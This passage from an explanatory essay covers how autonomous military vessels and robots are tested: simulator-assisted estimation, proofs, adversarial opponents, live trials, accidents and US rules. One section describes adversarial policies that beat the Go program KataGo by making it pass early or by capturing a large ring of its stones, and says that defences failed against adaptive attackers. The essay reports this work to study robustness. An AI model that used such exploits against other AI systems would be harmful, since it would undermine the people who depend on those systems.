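Badithela, Snyder and colleagues developed a similar method, SureSim, and tested it on a robot arm that moved toy kitchen items (*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, 2025). The table shows how much the gains in the two studies depended on the correlation.

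| Study | What the researchers measured | Paired trials | Correlation | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | A self-driving car's distance from the nearest vehicle at intersections | 138 | 0.995 | As precise as 807 real trials alone |
| Luo and colleagues | How well a four-legged robot kept to a commanded speed | 200 | 0.07 | Almost none |
| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm with a policy trained on one task | 60 | 0.72 | Over 25% fewer real trials |
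| Badithela and colleagues | Robot arm with a more general policy, four starting positions | 60 | 0.59 | Over 20% fewer real trials |
| Badithela and colleagues | The same policy without the hardest starting position | 60 | −0.05 | None |

The car's simulator reconstructed scenes from recorded drives, which helps explain the very high correlation. A vessel's simulator could replay a recorded coastline and traffic in the same way, but probably not every wave.

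For the four-legged robot, Luo and colleagues trained a small program on 50 of the pairs to predict the real result from the simulated one and the command. This raised the correlation to 0.62. They calculate that 145 pairs would then have been enough instead of 200, but they don't count the 50 pairs used for training, which bring the total to 195. The variance they report fell by only about 6 percent.

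SureSim saved fewer real trials than the limit of 1 − ρ² would suggest. At a correlation of 0.72, that limit is about 0.48, which would save roughly half of them. Two likely reasons are that SureSim always uses β = 1 and that its confidence intervals are wider because they are valid even for small samples. The extra width seems worthwhile, because in a test between two simulators, Badithela and colleagues found that intervals calculated by the *Sim2Val* method can miss the true value more often than they should.

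SureSim's guarantee assumes that the paired and extra trials come from the same population. The extra simulated objects came from a different collection than the 120 real ones, so in this experiment the guarantee holds only approximately. Adding more simulated runs also stopped helping after a few thousand, though the researchers tried up to 50,000.

In the last row of the table, the robot succeeded more often, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained. The same problem would arise with a well-trained vessel. If all 60 real missions succeed, developers have no real failures to compare with the simulated ones. By the formula for failure-free trials, the real failure rate could still be almost 5 percent, and the simulator might miss all of those failures. Luo and colleagues stress that their method estimates averages and that developers have to measure rare, severe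 outcomes separately.

Exact pairs are hard to get at sea because nobody can reproduce the same waves. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without them. It trains a program to predict results from related data, such as tests of earlier versions of the policy, and corrects the predictions with a small number of real results. For a driving policy, data from five earlier versions reduced the variance by 38.4 percent, although a detailed simulation stood in for real driving in that test. For driving in Germany, data from the United States reduced it by 15 to 20 percent. All the cases in the final estimate must still come from the place where the vehicle will operate, so missions in a friendly bay could help train the program but couldn't replace missions in the strait where the vehicle is going.

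Mahboob and colleagues use many simulators that may all be wrong. Before each real trial, their program uses the simulators' predictions to bet on whether the result will be above or below the current estimate, and gives more weight to trials with larger bets. On a robot arm, most versions came closer to the true average error than an ordinary average did, but a set of 17 simulators that were all biased in the same direction did not help. The evidence is thin because the 90 test series were overlapping stretches of the same 119 trials.

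### What a proof adds

A proof covers every case in the model, not just the episodes that somebody ran. Some proofs are short. For example, under the five starting rules for the minefield, the vehicle always turns left if the goal is dead ahead and the middle sonar cell shows an object at 100 units, because no other rule matches as many conditions. This holds whatever the other six cells show, so the proof covers at least 64 million combinations of readings.

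Checking that a neural network always follows a rule requires special software. Katz and colleagues describe *neural network verification*, which grew partly out of work on aircraft collision avoidance. A verification tool can check, for example, that a network always advises a pilot in level flight to climb when another aircraft is flying level below.

A proof can also cover a range of physical conditions. In the earlier example of a vessel avoiding an obstacle, the turn took about 107 metres of open water with a turning coefficient K of 0.10 and about 128 metres with 0.07. An engineer could prove that a turn begun 135 metres out clears the obstacle for every K between those values, including values that the random tests missed. Such a proof would be stronger than 3,000 successful episodes, which are consistent with a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 even in the simulator.

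The proof still depends on the model. If heavy cargo lowers K to 0.05, the vessel is outside the range that the proof covers. If the sonar misses the mine ahead, the vehicle may go straight on, even though the engineer's proof about its response to the reading still holds. A proof applies only to what engineers have written down, whereas testing at sea can show them what they left out. Even if they prove that the rules never fail in the model, an error of 0.001 per step still allows the vehicle to fail in up to 18 percent of real 200-step missions.

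## Opponents that the simulator does not contain

An estimated failure rate assumes that each danger stays as common as it was when engineers measured it. The vessel's choice of route doesn't affect how often a strong current runs through a channel. But a patrol boat that has waited in the channel on one day in ten may change how often it waits there once its crew learns that the vessel always comes that way, and records of past encounters show only how opponents behaved before they knew the vessel's habits.

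### Average performance and the best reply

Let u(π, y) be the success rate of a policy π against an opponent who behaves in way y, and let p(y) be how often the simulator produces that behaviour. Random trials estimate the average:

Σ p(y) × u(π, y)

An opponent who knows the policy can pick whichever behaviour works best against it, which game theorists call the *best reply*. The success rate then falls to

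min over y of u(π, y)

More trials don't bring the estimate any closer to this minimum.

Suppose a vessel has to pass an island on its west or east side, and one patrol boat waits on one of the two sides. The vessel gets through this often:

| | Boat waits in the west | Boat waits in the east |
|---|---|---|
| Vessel passes west | 18% | 98% |
| Vessel passes east | 98% | 18% |

In past encounters the opposing boat waited in the west one time in ten, so the simulator's boat does the same. A rule set that always passes west succeeds 18 percent of the time when the boat is waiting there and 98 percent of the time when it isn't, so it succeeds in 90 percent of simulated encounters (0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 98). Once the boat's crew knows that the vessel always passes west, they always wait there, and the vessel's success rate falls to 18 percent.

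A vessel that tossed a coin to choose its side would get through 58 percent of the time wherever the boat waited. No other way of choosing has a better worst case, so 58 percent is the *value* of this game for the vessel. A policy's *exploitability* is the value minus the policy's success rate against the opponent's best reply. It is 40 points for the rule set that always passes west and zero for the coin toss. A learner in this simulator would still discard the coin toss, because always passing west succeeds 90 percent of the time there and the coin toss only 58 percent.

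One compromise is for the vessel to pass west 70 percent of the time, in which case it averages about 71 percent in the simulator and gets 42 percent against the opponent's best reply. The right mix depends on how much an opponent can find out about the vessel, which can't be learned from the simulated encounters.

### The opponents in the Navy experiments

SAMUEL learned three tasks that involved another moving party. Schultz and Grefenstette report these success rates:

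| Task | What the other party did | Before learning | After 50 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evading a missile | Steered toward the plane's predicted position | 31% | 82% |
| Dogfighting | Followed fixed rules | 40% | 83% |
| Tracking | Moved at random | 22% | 72% |

These are real gains against moving targets, and in the dogfight the target could shoot back. But random flying already beat the enemy plane about 40 percent of the time, so the enemy can't have been a strong opponent. The 83 percent after learning may also include draws, because the paper uses "defeats" for the result before learning and "evades" for the result afterwards. The learner received full payoff for destroying the enemy, partial payoff for a draw and nothing if it was destroyed.

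In the tracking task, the learner had to keep the prey within sensor range without coming close enough to be noticed. The prey took a random course at a random speed and did not try to find the learner, but it often turned toward the learner by chance and trapped it. Prey that suspected it was being followed would presumably do this more often, so the same rules could score well below 72 percent against it.

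None of the three figures measures performance against a best reply. For the dogfight, the researchers could have measured this by fixing the learner's rules, which scored 83 percent, and having SAMUEL learn rules for the enemy, but the 1992 paper reports no such run.

### Self-play and populations of opponents

Developers can replace the scripted opponent with one that learns. In *self-play*, a policy trains against copies of itself, which suits a dogfight between identical planes. But an autonomous vessel and a patrol boat have different tasks, so a developer would create a separate policy for each and alternate between training one and training the other.

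When the vessel and the boat take turns learning, their policies can cycle. In the island example, the vessel learns to pass west while the boat waits in the east. The boat then learns to wait in the west, the vessel switches to the east, the boat follows, and the cycle repeats. Whichever policy the developer takes from the last round gets the vessel through only 18 percent of the time against the boat's best reply.

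*Fictitious play*, a procedure from 1951, avoids this. Each side chooses the best reply to the average of the other side's past behaviour, so old habits still affect the choice. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the averages approach a *Nash equilibrium*, in which neither side can do better by changing only its own behaviour. For the vessel, the equilibrium is the coin toss, which guarantees the 58 percent against every opponent in the game.

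Results from poker fit the theory. *StratFormer* (2026) describes a program that adapts to its opponent's habits. It gained 0.82 big blinds (the standard forced bet) per hand against the most exploitable of 12 opponents, but lost slightly by adapting to one that played close to equilibrium.

Fictitious play needs an exact best reply in every round, which nobody can compute for a realistic mission. Population methods use a learned reply instead. In *policy-space response oracles* (PSRO), the program keeps a collection of policies for each side and works out a mix of them that is hard to exploit. It then trains a new policy for each side against the other side's mix, adds it to that side's collection and repeats. If training always found the best reply, this process would end at an equilibrium. In practice it ends when training finds no better policy, which can happen even when one exists.

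An opponent that is harmless in open water may be dangerous in a narrow channel. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MAESTRO, a method that selects the opponent and the surroundings together.

Even a perfect equilibrium guarantees results only in the simulated game. If the real opponent has two boats and can wait on both sides of the island, the vessel gets through 18 percent of the time whichever side it takes, and the 58 percent guarantee no longer applies.

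Merchant ships need different treatment, because their crews also want to avoid a collision. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) deals with *self-sabotage*, in which a program rewarded for spoiling a shared task acts against its own interests to do so. A vessel trained among simulated ships that did this would learn to expect behaviour that real crews avoid.

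### Weaknesses that self-play left in Go programs

Self-play has produced programs far stronger than any human at the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained other programs solely to beat one of these, KataGo, which had already trained for the equivalent of more than 15,000 days on a single graphics processor.

Each attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. It could check how the copy would respond to any position but could not see the copy's weights. The first attacker trained with 0.13 percent as much computing as KataGo did, and it won 99.9 percent of its games against a version of KataGo that didn't look ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points.

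The researchers blocked this trick with a hand-written rule and trained a second attacker. It learned to let KataGo form a large ring of stones and then capture all of it, because KataGo failed to detect the danger. This attacker won all 1,048 games against the patched program when KataGo played without look-ahead. When KataGo used 4,096 search steps before each move, which makes it much stronger than the best human players, the attacker still won 95.7 percent of games.

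Both attackers beat KataGo but lose to human amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. The researchers could therefore learn little about KataGo's worst-case performance from its average strength. Self-play tends to remove weaknesses that a copy of the program can easily find and exploit, but KataGo's copies evidently didn't exploit this one.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. KataGo's developer had already added practice games that started from positions typical of the ring attack. The researchers also ran nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender trained against each other in turn. For the third defence, they built a Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer. They then trained new attackers against each one:

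| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move by the defender | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 version | New attack without a ring | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions, May 2024 version | Another retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
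| Nine rounds of training | Last attacker from those rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of training | Newly trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Different network type | Retrained ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 percent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the work by the research organisation FAR.AI. The practice positions stopped the original ring attack completely, and the program from the nine rounds was much harder to beat when it searched further ahead. But the newly trained attacker that won 81 percent of its games used less than 5 percent as much computing as the defender. Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes few resources, but that none of the three defences works against an attacker that can adapt.

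In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that the new attacks on the nine-round defender and on the different network were still ring attacks. The programs may therefore lack one concept rather than have an unlimited number of weaknesses. But they did not fully learn the defence from a large number of examples, while human novices can learn it from a short explanation. Tseng and colleagues suggest that PSRO and similar population methods might find and remove such attacks during training.

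*Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (Rubin, 2026) reports a more recent result from a card game. Rubin built a program that looks ahead before it plays. In head-to-head games, it was about as strong as the reigning champion program, which doesn't look ahead. After training against each program, an attacker won about 90 percent of its games against the champion and 62 percent against one version of Rubin's program, though the settings differed somewhat from those of the head-to-head games. Rubin's program is clearly the safer choice against an opponent who studies it, but it still loses most of those games.

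Go is a clean test of the idea, but an opponent at sea has one advantage over a Go attacker and one likely disadvantage. The advantage is a wider choice of actions. A Go attacker can only place a stone or pass, whereas an opponent at sea has many more options, some of which no simulator includes. The likely disadvantage is less practice. The Go attackers could play a frozen copy of the program as many times as they needed, which an opponent at sea could do only with a copy of the vessel's software. Without one, they would have to learn from a few real encounters, so the vessel may do considerably better than its best-reply figure suggests. Keeping the software secret is not complete protection, however, since the original ring attack won 2.5 percent of its games against the vision transformer, a program it had never trained against.

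### Jamming, false signals and attacks on software

An opponent can also interfere with the signals the vessel receives. Jamming drowns out a signal, while a false signal gives the vessel a plausible but wrong reading. A simulator can reproduce the effects of both by dropping or delaying messages, removing or gradually shifting the satellite position, or adding an object that isn't there.

The difficulty is knowing when these effects occur and how strong they are. The false mines in the minefield simulator appeared at random, but an opponent trying to mislead the vehicle would choose when to make them appear. Jamming also tends to block many messages in a row, so a simulator that drops each message independently will make long gaps in communication far too rare.

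Developers usually lack the data to model opponents better. A navy has good reason to hide which signals its vessels depend on, and its opponents hide what their equipment can do. Recordings of real jamming are therefore likely to be secret, and a civilian laboratory may have to guess what it looks like. Even a navy's own recordings cover only the equipment that an opponent has already chosen to use.

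Engineers can avoid some of the guesswork about a complete loss of satellite signal by testing the consequence instead of the cause. If a vessel can stop safely without any satellite position, it doesn't matter which device blocked the signal. False readings are harder to test because so many are possible. Engineers can test whether the vessel notices when its sensors disagree, but the result applies only to the kinds of false reading they tried.

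*Mission Assurance for Autonomous Underwater Vehicles* (Siil, 2021) presents a simulation testbed for faults and attacks inside the vehicle's own computers. The example is an AUV that takes tourists on underwater trips. A separate module checks the tour plan, monitors the trip, issues warnings and can permanently override the system it monitors. In such a testbed, engineers can assume that an attacker controls one component and test whether the rest of the vehicle stays safe.

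A testbed is less useful for discovering how an attacker would gain control. Attackers look for errors in the actual software, and a simplified simulated version doesn't contain them. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs the real software, so it can reveal more of these errors, but someone still has to think to try the right input.

### Fighter aircraft in live trials

The best-known military example of moving from a simulator to live trials involves an aircraft. In 2020 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) held a contest between AI programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters. According to Johns Hopkins APL's *AlphaDogfight Trials*, the laboratory supplied a series of increasingly capable simulated enemies for training, and the winning program won 5–0 against an experienced F-16 pilot who was also flying in a simulator.

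In December 2022, programs from four developers flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with a safety pilot on board. Their opponents and weapons were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", which it does not describe.

The X-62A flew against a real F-16 with a human pilot in September 2023, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, writes that the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Some of those changes may have had purposes other than correcting the simulator's errors, but the programs clearly were changed between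 the simulator and the dogfights.

These flights are good evidence that learned behaviour can control a real fighter safely near another aircraft, but much weaker evidence of how it would do against an enemy. The human pilot was a colleague flying under safety rules, and nobody has described a pilot who studied the program for months to find its weak points. When DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) appeared, the Defense Department had not said who won. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had earlier said that in DARPA's work on crewed against uncrewed combat, the AI wins routinely "with the way they structured the test".

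*Lockheed Martin Tactical AI Flies Live Missile-Evasion Tests* (Stickney) reports that the X-62A flew missile-evasion tests in February 2026 with a program that had trained in simulation, much as SAMUEL's simulated plane did in 1990. *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the Air Force and Lockheed Martin revealed only in August that the aircraft had made 27 intercepts in eight flights in April, using an infrared sensor. Even if these were 27 successes in 27 independent attempts, the true failure rate could still be about 10 percent, and that estimate would apply only to targets that behave like those in the tests. In July 2026, as AI began flying standard F-16s with conversion kits, DARPA's programme manager said that "many hard questions remain" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI (DARPA, 2026).

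### Underwater vehicles at Talisman Sabre 2025

A case more relevant to vessels comes from Talisman Sabre 2025, a military exercise led by the United States and Australia. Four AUVs had to patrol together, detect another underwater vehicle and send one of the four to follow it. *Use of Simulation to train AI for swarm based underwater behavior* (Drewes, Choroszucha and Cruz, 2025) is the participants' own account of the project. Drewes works for the contractor SAIC, Choroszucha works for the company that supplied the vehicles, and Cruz supports the Pentagon's research office.

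The team ran about 20,000 simulations and trained a neural network to choose which vehicle should follow the intruder. They defined the correct choice with their own formula, which weighed distance, angle and the effort of closing the gap in the formation. The network agreed with the formula in about 98 to more than 99 percent of the cases held back for checking, depending on the version. This score measures how well the network learned the formula, not how often the vehicles would keep track of an intruder.

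The basic simulations left out differences in current and errors in heading and position. A second simulator, from the vehicles' manufacturer, delivered every message and could not reproduce sonar data, so the team replayed recordings and used small ground robots with laser scanners as stand-ins. In the water, echoes from the surface, the seabed and debris interfered with the sonar. Messages arrived late, and the instruction to follow an intruder sometimes reached the chosen vehicle after the intruder was out of range. The team added sonar filters, reduced the number of messages and made the vehicles rely more on prediction.

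Drewes and colleagues say that testing in simulation and on stand-ins cut the time spent testing in the water by more than half. They based this on the hours spent in simulation and in the water, without comparing their project to a similar one that had no simulator, so the true saving is uncertain. They also report no success rate for the live runs. Integration and testing took less than six weeks, which shows that a team can find and repair such problems in that time. But these problems came from the water and the equipment. The intruder did not learn from one run to the next, so the exercise did not test how the vehicles would fare against one that did.

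### The case for rehearsing against simulated opponents

People who favour simulation argue, with good reason, that a learning vessel can fight hundreds of different opponents in a simulator without any ships being lost, which no navy could arrange at sea. The Go results partly support them, because the researchers found KataGo's weaknesses by playing simulated games. A developer who trains attackers against a vessel's policy may likewise find its weaknesses before an enemy does.

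Practice against a simulated adversary can also make a policy more robust overall. In *Structuring Robotic Harnesses Through Adversarial and Collaborative Play* (2026), one language model chose difficult scenes for a simulated robot while another revised the robot's program. After two cycles, the new programs succeeded in 194 test scenes where the old ones had failed, and failed in 39 where the old ones had succeeded. But the test scenes were random variations, so the result is evidence that the programs perform better on average, not that they can resist a new adversary.

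Human crews also train in simulators, and nobody demands proof that they could beat every possible enemy. An opponent who studies people can exploit them. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior Between Humans and LLMs* (2026), people played repeated rock-paper-scissors against programs that adapted to them. Against the two hardest programs, people won less often than they would have with equilibrium play, while several of the language models tested were not exploited.

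The comparison with crews is fair for training, but a crew can change its behaviour mid-mission if something seems wrong. A frozen policy will repeat its mistake whenever the same situation comes up, on every vessel that carries it. Tseng and colleagues mention defences that keep updating while attackers are still learning. A fleet could do something similar by sharing what each vessel experiences, if the vessel survives long enough to report it or the owner can work out why it was lost.

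Developers can at least measure how much a policy depends on its opponent not knowing it. They can freeze the policy, train new attackers against it with a stated amount of computing, and publish the worst result beside the average. *Enhancing Decision-Making with Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Fictitious Play* (2026) tests strategies written by language models this way, against an attacker that improves from round to round, and marks each method's worst round. For the rule set that always passes west of the island, such a test should give two figures, 90 percent and 18 percent.

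## Trials at sea and the decision to deploy

Tests against trained attackers still take place in a simulator. Developers usually take a vessel to sea in stages, each replacing another part of the simulation with something real, so that most faults turn up while they are still fairly cheap to repair.

### From the simulator to a limited deployment

The usual order is roughly as follows, though small projects often merge or skip stages.

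| Stage | What is real | Unknown it removes | What would send the vehicle back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Only the policy | Whether the policy copes with the conditions that engineers have modelled | Failures in random episodes or in a search |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | Onboard computers, wiring, fins | Whether the vehicle's equipment can carry out the policy in time | An overloaded computer, a fin that turns the wrong way |
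| Instrumented range | Hull, water, sensors | Whether the vehicle moves and senses as the simulator predicted | Tracks or detections outside limits set beforehand |
| Supervised open water | Weather and traffic that the testers did not choose | Whether policy, operators and procedures cope with surprises | An operator has to take over and engineers cannot explain why |
| Limited deployment | Ordinary crews, maintenance, long missions | Whether performance lasts | Damage, new software, or conditions outside the agreed limits |

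An instrumented range is a closed stretch of water where radar, cameras or underwater microphones track the vehicle independently of its own navigation. A vehicle with a faulty compass may log a perfect course, and only the independent track will show where it went.

There may be time for only 20 runs at a test range, too few to establish a low failure rate, so live runs are more useful as checks on the simulator. If engineers write down the simulator's prediction before each run, even a successful run can show that more work is needed before deployment. Suppose the simulator predicts that the vehicle will pass an obstacle at 12 metres, and it passes safely at 3. The prediction is wrong by nine metres, and the engineers need to know why before they rely on the simulator's other predictions.

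The vehicle should go back to the earliest stage that could have caught the fault. A fin that turns the wrong way needs a correction and another bench test. A wrong turning coefficient takes far more work to fix, because engineers have to refit the simulator and retrain the policy. They also have to repeat the bench and range tests, because the earlier results came from the old policy.

### Real vessels and virtual obstacles

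In a mixed trial, a real vessel avoids obstacles that exist only in its computer, as the *Sim2Sea* vessel did off its virtual coast. Several times a second, a program reads the vessel's position and heading, calculates the distance and bearing of each virtual obstacle, and adds the obstacles to the list of objects the sensors have found. The policy receives this combined list, in which real and virtual objects look the same.

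Adding virtual obstacles to the finished list of detected objects skips the detection step. If a real radar needs two seconds to confirm a new object, a vessel moving at 5 metres per second gets 10 metres less warning of a real buoy than of a virtual one. Engineers can add the delay artificially. They can also insert the obstacle earlier, as a simulated echo in the raw radar or sonar signal. Inserting the echo tests more of the vessel's software, but the result depends on how realistic the echo is.

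Position errors can make a mixed trial too easy. Suppose a vessel plans to pass a charted breakwater at 8 metres, but its satellite receiver places it 10 metres further away than it really is. It would hit a real breakwater, but if the trial takes the vessel's own position as the truth, the computer records a clear pass. On an instrumented range, engineers can find the collision by scoring the run from the independent track.

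Testers can also use a real boat and shift its reported position. If the boat stays 300 metres north of its reported position, the hulls will still be 300 metres apart when the autonomous vessel collides with it on screen. The boat's crew can then turn unexpectedly or refuse to give way, which few simulated ships do. Because the vessel has to ignore its own sensors' detections of the real boat, someone must be ready to stop the vessel if it turns north.

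Larger trials need many programs to exchange data. Mullins and colleagues connected their search tool to outside simulators through the Test and Training Enabling Architecture, a US military standard for linking test ranges, live vehicles and simulations.

A mixed trial still puts a real vessel at sea. When the vessel swerves around a virtual ship, nobody nearby can tell why it turned, so testers have to keep other boats off its planned course and out of every area it might turn into.

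### What has gone wrong in trials

In August 2024, a 16-foot autonomous vessel hit a rowing boat on the Patapsco River in Maryland. The US Coast Guard found that the test required the vessel's anti-collision system to be off.

A simulator would have predicted this, since a vessel that avoids nothing will run into whatever crosses its path, but engineers would have learned nothing new about the steering software. With the system off, other boats' safety depended on people, who had to keep the area clear, watch the water and stop the vessel in time. Testers could have rehearsed these tasks in a simulator, with the real operators at the controls and a rowing boat that appeared without warning. They could also have asked whether the test had to take place on water used by rowers.

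In another collision that month, an autonomous SeaTrac vessel, reportedly NOAA's, and a 45-foot pleasure craft hit each other off Monroe, Michigan, and were towed ashore still stuck together. NOAA (2024), the US ocean and atmosphere agency, records that the Coast Guard asked about the autonomous vessel's collision avoidance and also its lighting, which steering simulators rarely cover. If the other crew could not see the vessel, its steering rules may not have been the main problem.

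The US Navy had two accidents with drone boats in the summer of 2025. On 23 June, a support boat was towing a BlackSea Technologies drone boat when the drone boat suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, and its captain fell into the water but was unhurt. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) attributes the accident to a person who sent "an inadvertent command that turned the engine on".

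A simulator built to train a steering policy would almost certainly have missed this, because its episodes do not include towing. A better check is a table of the vessel's operating states and the permitted changes between them. No single command should be able to take a vessel from "under tow" to "engine on". Crews can also disconnect the engine before a tow so that no command can start it.

In July, a drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials worked on a software fault, another drone boat hit the stalled boat's starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water, according to Reuters. Saronic built one of the boats and its rival BlackSea built the other.

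A single anonymous source with direct knowledge told Reuters that both accidents involved software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit later paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplies software that controls some of the vessels. The pause doesn't show that L3Harris's software caused the collision, and the company stands by its product.

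A simulator could easily include a boat that stops dead in front of another. A search over faults, like the one the Navy group ran in 1993, might well have found the July collision if the simulation had contained both boats' software and the links between them. If the simulated links had been perfect, the search could have missed the fault. A hardware-in-the-loop test with both boats' real computers would have been more likely to reveal it.

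The procedure also needed attention, because one boat was travelling at high speed near another that had broken down. Testers could require every vessel to stop as soon as one stalls, but this only helps if the other vessels receive the stop command.

| Accident | Software | Crew, procedure and command links | Would a simulator have shown it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rowing boat, August 2024 | Anti-collision system off, as the test required | People had to keep the vessel and other boats apart | Yes, but only a rehearsal with the operators would have been useful |
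| Towed boat, June 2025 | Some failure, according to Reuters' source | Someone sent a command that started the engine | Probably not, unless it included towing and operators' mistakes |
| Stalled boat, July 2025 | One boat stalled; systems failed to communicate | The other boat kept moving at speed | Probably, if it included both boats' software and faulty links |

Three accidents are too few to show which kind of fault is most common. But in all three, the people running the trial mattered at least as much as the policy, and simulators for training policies usually leave those people out.

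### What the rules accept as evidence

The main US rule for autonomous weapons is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It covers semi-autonomous weapons and those that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence" that these weapons work as expected in realistic conditions against adaptive adversaries who take realistic countermeasures. Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS (2023) points out that "sufficient confidence" replaced the word "ensure" and is a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, since no test can ensure success against an opponent who is still adapting.

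The directive gives no number for "sufficient confidence", which might mean 20 successful trials or 3,000. Its reference to adaptive adversaries is more helpful. For the vessel that always passes west, a trial against a patrol boat with a fixed routine should not be enough. A trial against sailors who had studied the vessel and could choose where to wait would be much better.

The directive requires realistic developmental and operational tests before fielding but doesn't say how much of the evidence may come from a simulator, so the department's separate rules for accrediting simulators matter a great deal. After the first operational tests, each time the software changes, testers must check that critical safety features still work, using automated tools such as simulation "whenever feasible".

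The directive exempts unarmed platforms, so it would not cover the 1992 minefield vehicle or an unarmed patrol vessel that endangers other boats. Some armed systems also need no senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend an autonomous vessel against equipment such as drones or missiles. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review in urgent cases.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the 2023 directive. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* gives early September as the deadline, and Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that annual reviews are to follow. A developer should check for a newer version before relying on the 2023 requirements.

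Merchant ships have a separate code, the Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) Code, which the International Maritime Organization adopted in May 2026. Kei (2026), a vice president of the American Bureau of Shipping, describes it in *MASS Momentum* as non-mandatory and goal-based, and sees the industry moving from fully unmanned ships toward a range of supervised and remotely supported ones. According to The News International's *First global rulebook for autonomous ships to arrive on July 1* (2026), the code covers cargo ships and addresses who is liable for accidents and how a ship without a crew fights fires. A binding framework should follow by 2032.

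A goal-based code sets the result a ship must achieve and allows different ways of achieving it. Simulated evidence can fit such a code, but how much it counts will presumably depend on the national authority or classification society that assesses the ship. Two authorities could reasonably disagree about the same 3,000 simulated voyages, at least until they have some experience with how well such voyages predict real ones.

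### The US Navy's new vessels

The Navy is testing and buying autonomous vessels quickly. At the end of May 2026, it chose seven companies to test medium unmanned surface vessels at sea. Barrett (2026) reports in *US Navy selects companies for at-sea MUSV prototype testing* that testing was due to begin in July and end by October. Each company that completed the trials would receive $15 million and become eligible for production orders. The vessels had to carry 25 tons for 2,500 nautical miles at 25 knots and survive sea state 7, with waves of roughly six to nine metres.

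In late September, the Navy announced orders for 30 vessels from Galliano Marine Services, HII and Saronic. *US Navy taps 3 firms to build MUSVs* (Ceder, 2026) puts the price at around $40 million per vessel, or $1.2 billion in all. *US Navy plans 30 new medium unmanned surface vessels* (Naval Today, 2026) reports that all three companies had successfully completed the first phase of testing at sea.

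The schedule limits what that success can prove. A voyage of 2,500 nautical miles takes 100 hours at 25 knots, so a vessel sailing without a pause from the start of July to the end of September could complete about 20. Even if it never failed, its true failure rate could still be 14 percent per voyage. Testers also cannot ensure that a summer trial will encounter waves of six to nine metres, so they may have to rely on calculations, tank tests and simulation for those conditions.

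Soon afterwards, a large drone ship deployed with a carrier strike group for the first time. Kantor (2026), in *US Navy Deploys First Strike Group Equipped With A 'Large-Size' Drone Ship*, reports that the ship, reportedly the Leidos-built *Seahawk*, joined the group led by USS *Theodore Roosevelt* on 14 October. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao announced the deployment, according to Vincent (2026), in *US Navy deploys unmanned maritime drone to support carrier strike group*.

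The Navy had deployed unmanned surface vessels before. Barrett notes that *Seahawk* and three others spent five months in the Indo-Pacific. If *Seahawk* is the vessel with the carrier, it has spent far more time at sea than the new designs, so its deployment is poor evidence of how the 30 vessels on order will perform.

### How much testing should come first

*Prototype Warfare* (Josh Richards, The Maritime Executive, late November 2026) argues that the Navy should routinely experiment at sea. A 2,500-mile voyage shows that a vessel has endurance. If the Navy repeatedly operates it beside destroyers, supply ships and Marines, commanders can also learn how to use it when communications fail and whether the Navy asked for the right vessel.

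This is a good argument, and the exercise at Talisman Sabre supports it. Drewes and colleagues put their vehicles in the water and discovered that messages between the vehicles arrived late.

The case for more testing before fielding starts from the harm a mistake could do. In June 2026, Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the Secretary of Defense about the danger that a hasty revision of Directive 3000.09 could pose to US service members and allies. He asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of any change that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or limits commanders' judgement over the use of force. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the administration had given the Pentagon 90 days to rewrite the directive.

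The accidents of 2025 support that concern, since they happened in trials whose staff knew the boats were experimental. A supply ship's crew may know much less about what a nearby prototype can do. An opponent can also learn how the vessel behaves by watching an exercise at sea, but not if the Navy tests it in a secure simulator.

Routine experiments make sense for unarmed vessels with an operator who can intervene, in waters where a wrong turn endangers few people. Weapons should come after tests against people trying to defeat the vessel. The Navy also needs to be able to delay a purchase in response to the results. *Prototype Warfare* describes the sea demonstrations as still unfinished two months after the Navy announced its 30 orders. If that is right, some results will arrive too late to influence the first orders.

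### Learning that continues after deployment

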